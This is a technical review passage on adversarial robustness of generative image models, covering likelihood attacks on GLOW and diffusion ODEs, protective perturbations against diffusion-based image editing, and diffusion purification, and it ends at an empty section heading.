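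The attackers ran PGD against two flows, GLOW and RealNVP. They lowered the likelihood of real images and raised the likelihood of images made of random pixels. The table shows GLOW's average negative log-likelihood, in bits per dimension, on CIFAR-10 test images after the attack that lowers likelihood. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, out of 256 brightness levels.

| Images used in training | No attack | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 |
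|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Attacked only | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Both kinds | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

GLOW's score for one picture of a frog rose from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension at a perturbation limit of 8. A uniform density over all possible images gives each one 8 bits per dimension, so the altered frog was far less likely under GLOW than under that density. The increase was smaller for RealNVP, whose average for bedroom photographs rose from 2.7 to 19.8 bits per dimension after 50 PGD steps, compared with 4.8 under random noise.

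Part of such a drop in likelihood could be correct. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding alone gives each value an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 of a level. If photographs varied only by Gaussian noise of that size, moving every pixel by 8 levels would lower the log-likelihood by about 550 bits per dimension. The frog's drop of 150 is below this figure. The average drop of two million is far above it, and a Gaussian would need a standard deviation of 0.005 of a level to produce it. A few images may dominate the average, but GLOW's likelihood must be badly wrong on those images.

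The model failed more plainly under the attack on random pixels. After changes of at most 8 levels, an image of pure static still looked like static but received 4.2 bits per dimension, not far from the 3.4 of ordinary photographs and much better than the frog's 150.

A model can have a good average likelihood on photographs and still have a high-likelihood image near every piece of static. If we divide the 256 levels into 16 bands and keep one middle level from each, $2^{4D}$ images use only the kept levels, and every possible image lies within 8 levels of one of them. If a model gave each of these images a probability of $2^{-4.2D}$, together they would take up only $2^{-0.2D}$ of the total, or about $10^{-185}$ for CIFAR-10, leaving practically all of it for photographs.

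Pope and colleagues also solved the attack exactly for Gaussian models. At the mean, the worst perturbation follows the direction in which the data vary least, as in the example with standard deviation 0.01. If the covariance is the same in all directions, the worst perturbation pushes each point straight away from the mean. Retraining on the perturbed points keeps the mean and widens the Gaussian, which makes the likelihood less sensitive to perturbations.

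Their formulas show that this defence can make a correct model inaccurate. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and an L2 limit of 3.3, the attack lowers the exact log-likelihood by 188 nats on average. After ten rounds of retraining, the attack lowers the model's log-likelihood by only 59 nats, but the log-likelihood of unperturbed points has fallen by about 720 nats. The original 188-nat drop was correct, so the reduced sensitivity is an error. The defence also does nothing against an attacker who adds one fixed perturbation to every input, because retraining then only shifts the mean and the same attack works again.

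GLOW's likelihoods were already wrong before retraining, which probably removed some large errors. Training on attacked images alone raised the value for clean images from 3.4 to 4.7, while training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images gave 3.6 with almost the same resistance to attack. It remains unknown whether 5.9 is the right value for an image altered by 8 levels.

### Attacks through the probability flow ODE

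Arvinte and colleagues ran similar tests on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model that Song and colleagues had released. Attacking the model's likelihood requires the gradient of the whole likelihood calculation, including the numerical solution of the ODE, with respect to the image. Arvinte's team solved the ODE on a fixed grid of times, which made the calculation a chain of differentiable steps. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first, then gives the exact gradient, but the computer has to store the intermediate results of every step.

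For this reason, the attack used a fast solver with 21 steps and a single fixed random vector for estimating the divergence. The reported likelihoods come from an accurate solver with 1,001 steps and fresh random vectors, so an attack cannot succeed only because of the particular vector it used. Both solvers use a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the flow four times per step. A simpler method with the same amount of computation overestimated the likelihood by twice as much. Even with the 21-step solver, each gradient step took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of graphics memory, so a full run of 500 gradient steps would take nearly five hours.

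All six attacks try to raise the likelihood. They differ in where they start and how far they may go:

| Attack | Start and constraint | Fast | Accurate | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 test image | 2.38 | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | Test image, each coordinate within 0.06 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.783 |
| High-complexity | As near-sample, with a reward for fine detail | 2.41 | 2.18 | 0.876 |
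| Reverse integration | Noise vector of a test image, each coordinate within 0.16, no limit on the change in the image | 4.67 | 6.69 | 0.400 |
| Random region | Image of Gaussian noise, each coordinate within 0.16 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior-only | As random region, but raising only the log-density of the final noise vector | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Unrestricted | Uniform grey image, any pixel values from $-1$ to 1 | 4.88 | 3.72 | 0.603 |

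The two middle columns give the log-likelihood per dimension for one example of each attack, where higher means more probable. The last column gives the image's size as a lossless PNG file, in bytes per coordinate. Arvinte and colleagues use this size to measure complexity, because images with large smooth areas compress better than noisy ones.

Arvinte and colleagues ran the attacks on 20 images, and none produced an image with both high likelihood and high complexity. The attack on random regions never raised the likelihood above the average for real test images, whereas GLOW had assigned altered static almost the likelihood of a photograph. The limit on changes was also larger here, about 20 brightness levels compared with 8 for GLOW. Reverse integration turned one picture of a vehicle into the outline of a cat. They read this as a good sign, because attacks on robust classifiers also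 tend to produce recognisable shapes. They conclude that the estimator is robust against attacks designed to achieve high likelihood and high complexity together.

This is a narrower kind of robustness than the definition above requires. Only the near-sample and high-complexity attacks keep the result close to a real image, so only they can produce a log-likelihood adversary. The near-sample attack raised the log-likelihood of the example image by 1.16 nats per dimension, or 3,564 nats in total, by making the image slightly smoother. This increase is a large error in the model only if the true density does not rise as much when a photograph is smoothed in this way.

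PNG file size gives a rough measure of an image's complexity. The near-sample attack reduced file size by 0.15 bits per coordinate but raised the model's log-likelihood by 1.7 bits per coordinate, about eleven times as much. Reverse integration reduced file size by 3.2 bits per coordinate and raised log-likelihood by 6.3, about twice as much. Most of the near-sample gain is therefore not matched by a reduction in file size, though PNG recognises only simple patterns and a better measure of complexity might account for more of it.

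Saving the image to an ordinary file could also lose much of the gain from reverse integration, which reached a log-density of 6.69 per dimension. On a pixel scale from $-1$ to 1, one brightness level is about 1/128 wide. A uniform log-density of 4.85 per dimension over a cube one level wide gives a total probability of one. Because 6.69 is higher, the peak that this attack found must be narrower than one brightness level, and ordinary image files round pixels to the nearest level.

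The search for complex images with high likelihoods may also have missed some. The near-sample attack stabilized after about 400 steps, but reverse integration and the unrestricted attack never fully converged, and the attack on random regions sometimes diverged. Arvinte and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking, in which gradients give an attacker poor directions even where a weakness exists. The prior-only attack converged more smoothly and did about as well overall, although its example in the table has a lower likelihood.

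None of the six attacks tries to make a real photograph look improbable, which was the attack that raised GLOW's average to two million. This leaves the more alarming result on flows without a counterpart here. (Yeats and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 images, in order to test a penalty on the score's steepness.)

Attacks that use less memory could run longer and use more accurate solvers. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacks detectors of AI-generated images, some of which run an image backwards through a diffusion ODE. It computes gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second ODE in the opposite direction instead of storing every step, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Its PGD attack targets the detector's label, but the same method would give gradients of a likelihood.

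### Whether smoother images really are more probable

The near-sample result depends on how smoothing changes the true density, and an accurate model should assign somewhat higher likelihood to smoother images. If a photograph is a clean scene plus Gaussian camera noise, the version with the highest density has no noise, although the camera never produces it. Removing typical noise raises the log-density by half a nat per coordinate, whatever the strength of the noise.

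The attack gained 1.16, more than twice that, but photographs also differ in how much fine detail they contain. Images with little detail occupy a much smaller volume than images with a lot, so their density can be much higher even if they are no more common. If the amount of detail varies over a wide range, shrinking all the detail in an image by a factor $c$ raises the log-density by roughly $\log c$ per coordinate, which is 1.16 for a factor of 3.2. The gain is therefore possible under a plausible true density, but no one has shown that CIFAR-10 images have such a density.

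Diffusion models assign much higher likelihoods to smooth images. In the tests by Arvinte and colleagues, images of a single colour scored between 4.63 and 7.55 per dimension, against 2.33 for the photograph in the table. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) blurred 192 photographs of faces by six amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, sharp and blurred, the correlation between likelihood and the amount of information in the image, measured by PNG size, was 97% in absolute value. The wide range of blur in the sample will have raised that figure.

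They also searched for the images with the highest likelihood under diffusion models. Their sampler follows the reverse equation down from a chosen noise level without adding fresh noise. Starting from low noise produced blurry pictures, and starting from moderate noise produced cartoon-like drawings, even though the training sets contained no cartoons. Both kinds of image had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. The models could still be correct, because the point of highest density can never occur in practice, like the photograph without camera noise.

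The preference for simple images also appears when the density is computed without the ODE. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trains a network to give a normalized density directly. The images it rates most probable are mostly single objects on plain backgrounds, while those it rates least probable are full of texture. The ranking also depends on which density is used. *Learning $\omega$-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) scores photographs with a mixture of their log-density within a category and their log-density overall, controlled by a power $\omega$. In its hammerhead shark examples, simple compositions ranked highest at low $\omega$, and more complex scenes joined them at higher values.

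In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) give better evidence of error. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by the density a model assigned them, then trained new models on only the lowest tenth, which were the most complex. Simple images are almost absent from this selection, so its true density should be low for them. The new models still assigned the highest density to simple test images. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 1.00 for GLOW and between 0.80 and 0.98 for iGPT and PixelCNN++, two models that predict an image pixel by pixel.

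GLOW and iGPT kept most of their ranking after training on a single complex image, but PixelCNN++ did not, and its correlation fell to 0.13. Untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ networks showed no preference for smooth images, so the preference must develop during training, and it does so even with data that don't justify it. This weakens the argument that smooth images get high likelihoods because they are more probable. Lu and colleagues only ranked images with an existing diffusion model and did not retrain one in this way. The diffusion model's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with compressibility and 0.89 with the ranking by PixelCNN++.

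Lu and colleagues also tested GLOW trained on CIFAR-10, which gives higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, a well-known failure when likelihood is used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They added random noise of less than two brightness levels to the house numbers, which raised the variance of their pixels only from 0.05023 to 0.05027. The house numbers then scored below CIFAR-10. The model is certainly sensitive to the noise, but the drop in likelihood may be correct, since a smooth image with noise on it is unusual among smooth images.

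Arvinte and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the complexity from the log-likelihood, and they think the corrected score would be safe for detecting unfamiliar inputs. With GLOW, a similar correction left the images in nearly the same order, from simple to complex, and the corrected score had a correlation of 0.96 with compressibility. The correction can therefore move the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs without removing the model's preference for simple images. The tests on the ODE also do not rule out that an attacker could exploit the corrected score.

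### Why a good score can give a bad likelihood

A network can match the true score very closely and still give poor likelihoods through the ODE, so an imperfect score network might not be the only explanation for the errors so far. Each noise level involves three distinct gradients: the true score $\nabla\log p_t$, the network's output $s_\theta$, and $\nabla\log p_t^{\mathrm{ODE}}$, the gradient of the log-density that the ODE actually defines. Training brings $s_\theta$ close to $\nabla\log p_t$, but the change in the model's likelihood under a perturbation is the integral of $\nabla\log p_t^{\mathrm{ODE}}$.

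*Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* proves that the gap between the data and the ODE's distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0,p_0^{\mathrm{ODE}})=\mathrm{KL}(p_T,p_T^{\mathrm{ODE}})+\tfrac12\int_0^T g(t)^2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[(s_\theta-\nabla\log p_t)\cdot(\nabla\log p_t^{\mathrm{ODE}}-\nabla\log p_t)\right]dt .$$

The integral multiplies the network's error by the error of the ODE's gradient. Score matching makes the first factor small on average but does not directly control the second, so the product can still be large. For the reverse SDE, the corresponding bound contains only the network's squared error, so a small training loss is enough to keep the bound small.

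The second factor can be large because the log-likelihood adds up the divergence of the flow, which depends on the slope of the network's output. A small, high-frequency ripple barely changes the output but greatly changes its slope. For example, suppose the data are spread evenly over a wide region of a 3,072-dimensional space, so the true score inside it is zero, and let $f=0$ and $g=1$. Suppose also that the network outputs $0.01\sin(1000x)$ in each coordinate from $t=0$ to $t=0.1$ and the exact score after that.

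The mean squared error is 0.00005 per coordinate, and the bound for the random equation is 0.008 nats for the whole image. But the slope of the ripple reaches 10. At $x=0$ the flow converges at a rate of 5, which lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 over a time of 0.1. At $x=\pi/1000$, about 0.003 away, the flow diverges at the same rate and raises the log-likelihood by 0.5. An attacker who moves every coordinate from a trough to the next crest raises the log-likelihood by 1 nat per coordinate, or 3,072 nats in total, while the true density does not change. On the usual pixel scale, the move is less than half a brightness level. On average over the data, the ripple lowers the ODE's log-likelihood by about 190 nats.

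The example shows that a low score-matching loss does not rule out ripples like this one, though real networks may not contain them. It also shows why an attacker has to differentiate through the solver. An attacker who followed the network's output at low noise would be maximizing the wrong function, since the output here never exceeds 0.01 while the gradient of the ODE's log-density is in the hundreds.

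To control the second factor, *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* bounds the errors in the score, its matrix of derivatives, and the gradient of its divergence. A training method that also matches the two derivative terms gave better likelihoods on synthetic data and CIFAR-10. In a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the true density is known, it corrected a visible error that ordinary score matching had produced in the density near $-0.25$. However, the theorem assumes that the errors are small at every point in space, which training data cannot ensure in regions they do not reach. *Adaptivity and Convergence of Probability Flow ODEs in Diffusion Generative Models* (2025), which analyses how well ODE samplers reproduce the data, also needs a separate term for errors in the score's derivatives.

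The practical size of the problem varies between models. With ordinary training, the type of diffusion process that gave the best samples on CIFAR-10 had an ODE likelihood of 3.45 bits per dimension, against 3.13 for another type. Karczewski and colleagues compared the ODE's likelihood with an estimate of the random equation's likelihood on 512 generated images from each of two CIFAR-10 models. The correlations were 0.996 and 0.999, with closer agreement for the model trained for sample quality. The two likelihoods therefore rank a model's own generated images almost identically. However, those images come from the regions where the network is most accurate, and an attacker can choose images outside those regions.

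Flow matching, a newer way of training generative models, fits the velocity of the flow instead of the score. Its likelihoods come from the same integral of the divergence. Its ordinary loss measures the squared error in the velocity but not in its slope, so a ripple could distort the likelihoods in the same way. Arvinte and colleagues named flow matching as a target for further attacks but did not test it.

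## Attacks on the denoiser, in pixel space and in latent space

An attack on the denoiser takes much less compute than one on the ODE likelihood, because the attacker can differentiate one evaluation of the network instead of a whole path. This has let researchers run these attacks on hundreds of images and on much larger models.

### Maximising the noise-prediction error

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the error in the noise it predicts. The standard attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the same error:

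$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\right\|^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The attacker can't compute the average error exactly because it covers all noise levels and all draws of the noise. At each PGD step, the attacker draws one time $t$ and one noise vector $\epsilon$ and uses the gradient of the error for that pair. A typical run takes 100 steps. In a latent model, the attacker adds the noise to the encoder's code for the image, and the gradient passes back through both the denoiser and the encoder.

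Researchers developed the attack to protect pictures from imitation. An artist or photographer adds the perturbation before publishing a picture, hoping that a diffusion model will fail to edit it or copy its style. *DIA* (2025) traces attacks on the diffusion loss to AdvDM. PhotoGuard attacks the encoder instead, moving the picture's code towards that of a different picture.

Most of the experiments measure damage with SDEdit, an editing method that adds a moderate amount of noise to a picture and then denoises it. The attack succeeds if the edit of the perturbed picture is much worse than the edit of the original. The attacker therefore wants a high FID, which normally indicates a poor model.

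### The case against the encoder

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, argue that diffusion models are robust and that the damage attacks do to latent models comes from the encoder. Earlier attacks all targeted latent models, where a perturbation reaches the denoiser only through the encoder. The encoder enlarges the perturbation, so the denoiser receives a latent code far from the original. The denoiser is robust to perturbations applied directly to the code, and the same attack fails on pixel-space models, which have no encoder. Xue and Chen attribute the denoiser's robustness to its training on Gaussian noise of many strengths.

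The evidence on the encoder comes from an earlier paper, *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which perturbed cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits with three attacks. After both spaces were normalised, the largest change in any coordinate of the code was up to about ten times the largest change in any pixel. The edited pictures also resembled perturbed pictures that had been encoded and decoded without any denoising, so much of the damage was present before the denoiser ran.

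Even a sound encoder can enlarge a perturbation tenfold. Suppose one number in the code is a weighted sum of the 192 pixel values in an 8 by 8 colour patch, each with weight $+1/\sqrt{192}$ or $-1/\sqrt{192}$. An attacker who changes every value by the same amount, matching the sign of its weight, changes the sum by $\sqrt{192}$, or about 14, times that amount, whereas random changes mostly cancel. Because of the normalisation, this 14 is not directly comparable with the measured ten, but any layer that combines many pixels, including the first layers of a pixel-space denoiser, can enlarge a perturbation in this way. The ratio explains how a small perturbation becomes a large change in the code, but it does not prove that encoders are unusually fragile.

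Attacking the latent code directly is a better test. Xue and colleagues ran PGD on the code with a limit of 0.5 per coordinate, nearly ten times the limit for pixels after normalisation. The denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable. They suggest the random noise in its input may explain this.

Two further results in the same paper support these claims. The first comes from repeating the standard attack without the denoiser's derivative in the gradient, which halved the memory and time required. If the attack relied on steep places in the denoiser, this change should have made it much weaker. For the mildest edits, however, the simplified attack raised the FID from 62 for unperturbed pictures to 243, nearly as much as the full attack, which raised it to 252. The second result comes from reversing the attack so that it lowered the noise-prediction error, which still raised the FID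 to 199. If edits go wrong whether the error rises or falls, a large error in the predicted noise cannot be the main cause of the damage.

The reversed attack, which lowers the noise-prediction error, made the edits blurry. Lowering this error tends to make a picture more probable under the model, because a suitably weighted sum of noise-prediction errors is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. The blur is therefore consistent with the result of the near-sample attack on the likelihood, which made photographs smoother.

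Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, found the same pattern when a model learns from the attacked pictures. They used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a few pictures of one subject so that it can generate that subject in new scenes. Attacks on the pictures themselves can badly distort what such a model learns. Yang and colleagues instead ran PGD on the codes, without the encoder, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The attacked codes decoded into pictures with an altered style, and the fine-tuned model generated very similar images, so it had learned what the codes contained and did not break down. The experiments were small, and the results were judged by eye.

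### Six models at three perturbation sizes

Xue and Chen's main new evidence is a comparison of three latent and three pixel-space models. They perturbed pictures with the noise-prediction attack, edited them with SDEdit and measured the FID of the edits. The latent models include Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and the Diffusion Transformer (DiT), which uses a transformer as its denoiser. The pixel-space models include Guided Diffusion, which works at 256 by 256 pixels, and DeepFloyd IF, which generates a 64 by 64 picture in its first stage and enlarges it in its second.

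| Model | Denoises | FID, no attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | SSIM, no attack | SSIM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Code | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Code | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Code | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
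| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

At the largest limit, 16/255, the attack raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by 181 and that of Guided Diffusion by 1. But the FID can miss changes in individual pictures, so the last two columns give structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of each edit with the original picture and equals 1 for identical pictures. By this measure, the attack had some effect on two of the pixel-space models. SSIM fell by 0.09 for Guided Diffusion, about a quarter of the drop for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of the drop for Guided Diffusion may come from the perturbation itself remaining in the edited picture.

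No two of the models differ only in whether they have an encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. DiT and Guided Diffusion come closest, since both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only DiT is a transformer. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF takes a 64 by 64 version of the picture as a guide, which helped it withstand the attack because Xue and Chen left that guide fixed while they attacked the larger picture. Guided Diffusion had no such guide and worked at full size, so it gives the strongest evidence for their view.

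Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks on pixel-space models. One differentiates through the whole editing process, and the other pushes the prediction towards a chosen target picture. Neither succeeded, judging by their visual examples. A later version of the work, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, adds that attacks designed for pixel-space models also failed. If pixel-space models are this robust, they should be good at removing protective perturbations from pictures, and Xue and Chen go on to use them for this purpose.

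### Why the attack could miss a weakness

Training on Gaussian noise cannot fully explain the denoiser's resistance. Halfway through the noise schedule of Ho, Jain and Abbeel, the image is scaled to 0.28 of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.96. A perturbation of 16/255 is 0.125 on a pixel scale from $-1$ to 1, so it shrinks to 0.035, and the noise in each pixel is 27 times larger. But over all 196,608 coordinates of a 256 by 256 colour image, the perturbation has a length of 15.6, while the noise along its direction still has a standard deviation of 0.96. It therefore stands out by 16 standard deviations, and a detector given the pattern would find it almost every time. The information that an attack needs survives the noise, so whether the attack works depends on how the network responds to it.

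The attack also maximises a quantity that can rise without any damage. Consider a perfect denoiser and one direction in which the data are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. Take an image at the mean and move it by $\delta$. Under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error in the predicted noise is

$$\frac{s^4+\sigma^2\delta^2}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^2},$$

and the denoised image moves by $\delta\,s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. The next table compares a direction in which the data vary widely with one in which they hardly vary, for $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$.

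| Spread of the data, $s$ | Rise in the squared error | Movement of the denoised image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |

The error rises 25 times as much in the narrow direction, although the output moves 2,000 times less. The denoiser treats an off-manifold perturbation as noise and removes it, which produces a large error because the perturbation was not part of the noise that the attacker drew. PGD on this loss therefore favours the perturbations that a good denoiser removes best. PGD's failure on Guided Diffusion is good evidence that the model removes such perturbations, but much weaker evidence about perturbations in other directions.

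Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning*, measured a related effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They split the predicted noise into a part parallel to the perturbation and a part perpendicular to it. Each denoising step subtracts the predicted noise, so the parallel part cancels some of the perturbation. As PGD raised the squared error, the predicted noise grew in magnitude and cancelled more of the perturbation, so the remainder could shrink. They therefore replaced the squared error with one minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true noise, which does not depend on the prediction's magnitude.

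Their other explanation is that random draws make the attacker's gradient unstable. Even at a fixed noise level, the gradient pointed in very different directions for different noise vectors. If the random part of one gradient entry has a standard deviation ten times the entry's mean, a single draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging over 100 draws raises this to 84% but takes 100 times the computation, so this kind of noise makes a weakness harder to find without removing it.

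Li and colleagues kept one noise vector for each picture and averaged gradients over five noise levels per step, without increasing the total number of gradients. They tested the changes on 500 photographs of faces with a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | FID of the edits |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| Standard noise-prediction attack | 84.7 |
| With the cosine loss | 87.0 |
| With fixed noise | 94.4 |
| With fixed noise and the cosine loss | 91.8 |
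| With both, and averaging over noise levels | 99.5 |

Fixing the noise accounts for most of the gain. The cosine loss adds little by itself, and when the noise is already fixed it slightly lowers the FID, though a measure of perceptual difference rises a little. These results support unstable gradients better than cancellation as the explanation. They also show that a stronger attack than the standard one was possible with the same amount of computation. But every picture passed through an encoder, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the denoiser.

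### Attacking the features inside the denoiser

The denoisers in pixel-space models are usually U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the image through downsampling blocks, processes the result in a middle block, and enlarges it again through upsampling blocks. Shortcuts carry features from the early blocks directly to the late ones. Yang and colleagues ran the noise-prediction attack on a pixel-space U-Net and compared its internal outputs for clean and attacked images. The outputs hardly differed in the downsampling and middle blocks, differed strongly partway through the upsampling blocks, and became similar again at the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that they became similar again because the shortcuts bring in early features that the attack has barely changed.

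The standard attack had thus left the middle block almost untouched, so its failure gives no indication of what would happen if those features changed. Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, attack the middle block directly. At each step they add noise to the clean and the attacked image at the same randomly chosen level, pass both through the frozen U-Net, and compare the features of the middle block. They approximate each set of features by a Gaussian, with means $\mu,\mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma,\Sigma'$, and maximise the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two:

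$$W_2^2=\|\mu-\mu'\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

In one dimension this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Shih and colleagues limit how far the attacked picture may differ from the original in the features of VGG16, an image-recognition network, rather than capping the change in each pixel. The search alternates between a step that raises the distance in the middle block and a step that reduces the VGG16 difference when it exceeds the limit. A second version changes the picture's code in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decodes it after every step, which makes the result look more natural. The attack uses this autoencoder only to build the perturbation, and the attacked model has none.

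The experiments covered three pixel-space models at 256 by 256, each trained on a single subject (churches, cats or faces). Each test used 30 pictures, half of them from the model's own training data. A run of 300 steps took about 300 seconds and 24 GB of graphics memory. The edits started from the halfway noise level and used the same random draws for the clean and the attacked picture, so that the two edits could be compared directly.

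The feature attack changed the edits more than the noise-prediction attacks did, even though it damaged the input pictures far less. The internal features of a clean and an attacked picture had a similar structure at the halfway noise level, then drifted apart as denoising went on. The small early difference seems to grow because each step passes its output to the next. Perturbations built on the church model worked almost as well on a separate model trained on bedrooms.

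Shih and colleagues concede that the visual quality of their attacks is lower on pixel-space models than on latent ones. On a latent model, their basic attack reduced the structural similarity of the edits to 0.14 for churches, 0.18 for cats and 0.21 for faces. AdvDM and Mist, which combines the noise-prediction loss with an attack on the encoder, gave values between 0.14 and 0.26. The new loss therefore had little advantage when the model had an encoder.

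The two papers together support a narrower claim than either title suggests. Pixel-space models resist PGD on the noise-prediction error at limits up to 16/255, and Shih and colleagues found similar resistance when they ran the older attacks themselves. But the models do not resist every perturbation that leaves a picture recognisable. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the new loss, because the limits differ. Shih and colleagues used attack steps of 50/255 and 100/255, each larger than the entire change that Xue and Chen allowed, and relied on the visual limit to keep the picture close to the original. When they combined the old noise-prediction loss with their own search and visual limit, it disrupted the edits even more than their attack did, but the inputs looked much worse. A fair test would run both losses on Guided Diffusion with the same limit on each pixel.

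The measurements also don't establish that the score is wrong. A correct denoiser should preserve real differences between two pictures, and a perturbation built with an autoencoder may contain such differences, so part of the gap between the two edits could be correct. Badly corrupted edits are stronger evidence of error, because a correct model should produce a realistic picture from almost any input with that much noise. The size of the error remains unknown without a reference for how the perfect denoiser's output would have changed.

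### Transformers and newer attacks

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) already attacked internal features, distorting those of each module of a latent model separately, because a diffusion model has no obvious counterpart to a classifier's wrong label. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) extends the idea to all blocks of the U-Net and argues that the final noise prediction poorly reflects the computations that produce it. Yang and colleagues' measurements support this, since large internal differences had mostly disappeared by the output.

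Many recent image editors use a diffusion transformer in place of a U-Net. The transformer splits the latent code into patches, and attention layers determine how much each patch draws on the others and on the text. *Copying As Defense* (2026) attacks the attention from the new image to the picture being edited. It increases this attention until the editor copies its input, because suppressing it would let the model generate a new image. The attack targets early layers, which avoids differentiating through an entire model with billions of parameters. The copied picture can look perfect, so neither the noise-prediction error nor the FID would be a good measure of the attack's success.

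Measures of success have also been misleading for older editing models. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that edits of perturbed images usually matched the text instructions better than edits of the originals. A perturbation can therefore change the output substantially and still give the user the edit they asked for.

Other recent attacks need less computation or depend less on one model. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a diffusion model once to generate perturbations, instead of running a separate PGD search for every picture. *DiE-VL* (2026) describes a method that estimates the gradient of the complete denoising process from finite differences, by changing the input slightly and observing the output. According to the paper, existing protections fail when one picture has to withstand both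 a change of editing model and ordinary processing such as compression. The diffusion transformers in these editing models still denoise a latent code, so attacks on them do not establish how robust a denoiser is when it works directly on pixels.

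## Attacks on defences that use a diffusion model to clean inputs

Purification adds noise to an input and then removes it. This works only if the score near an altered image leads back to an image that the classifier labels correctly.

In an early version of this defence, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) randomly perturbed the input, then followed a learned score in small steps towards more probable images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) replaced this with DiffPure, which runs part of the forward diffusion process to add noise, then follows the reverse equation back to a clean image. On CIFAR-10, it applies the first 100 of 1,000 noising steps. Most later attacks target DiffPure.

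### How much noise to add

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of each data point is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and determines the label. The second is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01, so moving along it leads away from the data. An attacker takes a point near $(1, 0)$ and shifts its second coordinate by 0.1. The defender adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and follows the probability flow ODE back, using the exact score. This multiplies the attacker's shift by $0.01/\sqrt{0.01^2+\sigma^2}$. The first coordinate returns to $-1$ or $+1$, whichever has the same sign as the noisy value.

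| Noise level $\sigma$ | Share of the attack that remains | Chance of returning to the wrong point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 31% |

Adding too little noise leaves the attack in place, and adding too much erases the content that determines the label. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its original class.

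The best noise level also varies between images. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show a CIFAR-10 dog that the classifier labels correctly after 60 noising steps but misclassifies as a frog after 100. For another image, 100 steps are too few to remove the attack. They set the noise for each image according to the length of the learned score, which grew steadily as they increased the perturbation from 0 to 8/255. The score network therefore detects these perturbations as departures from the data, though it may not lead the image back to the right place.

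### DiffAttack

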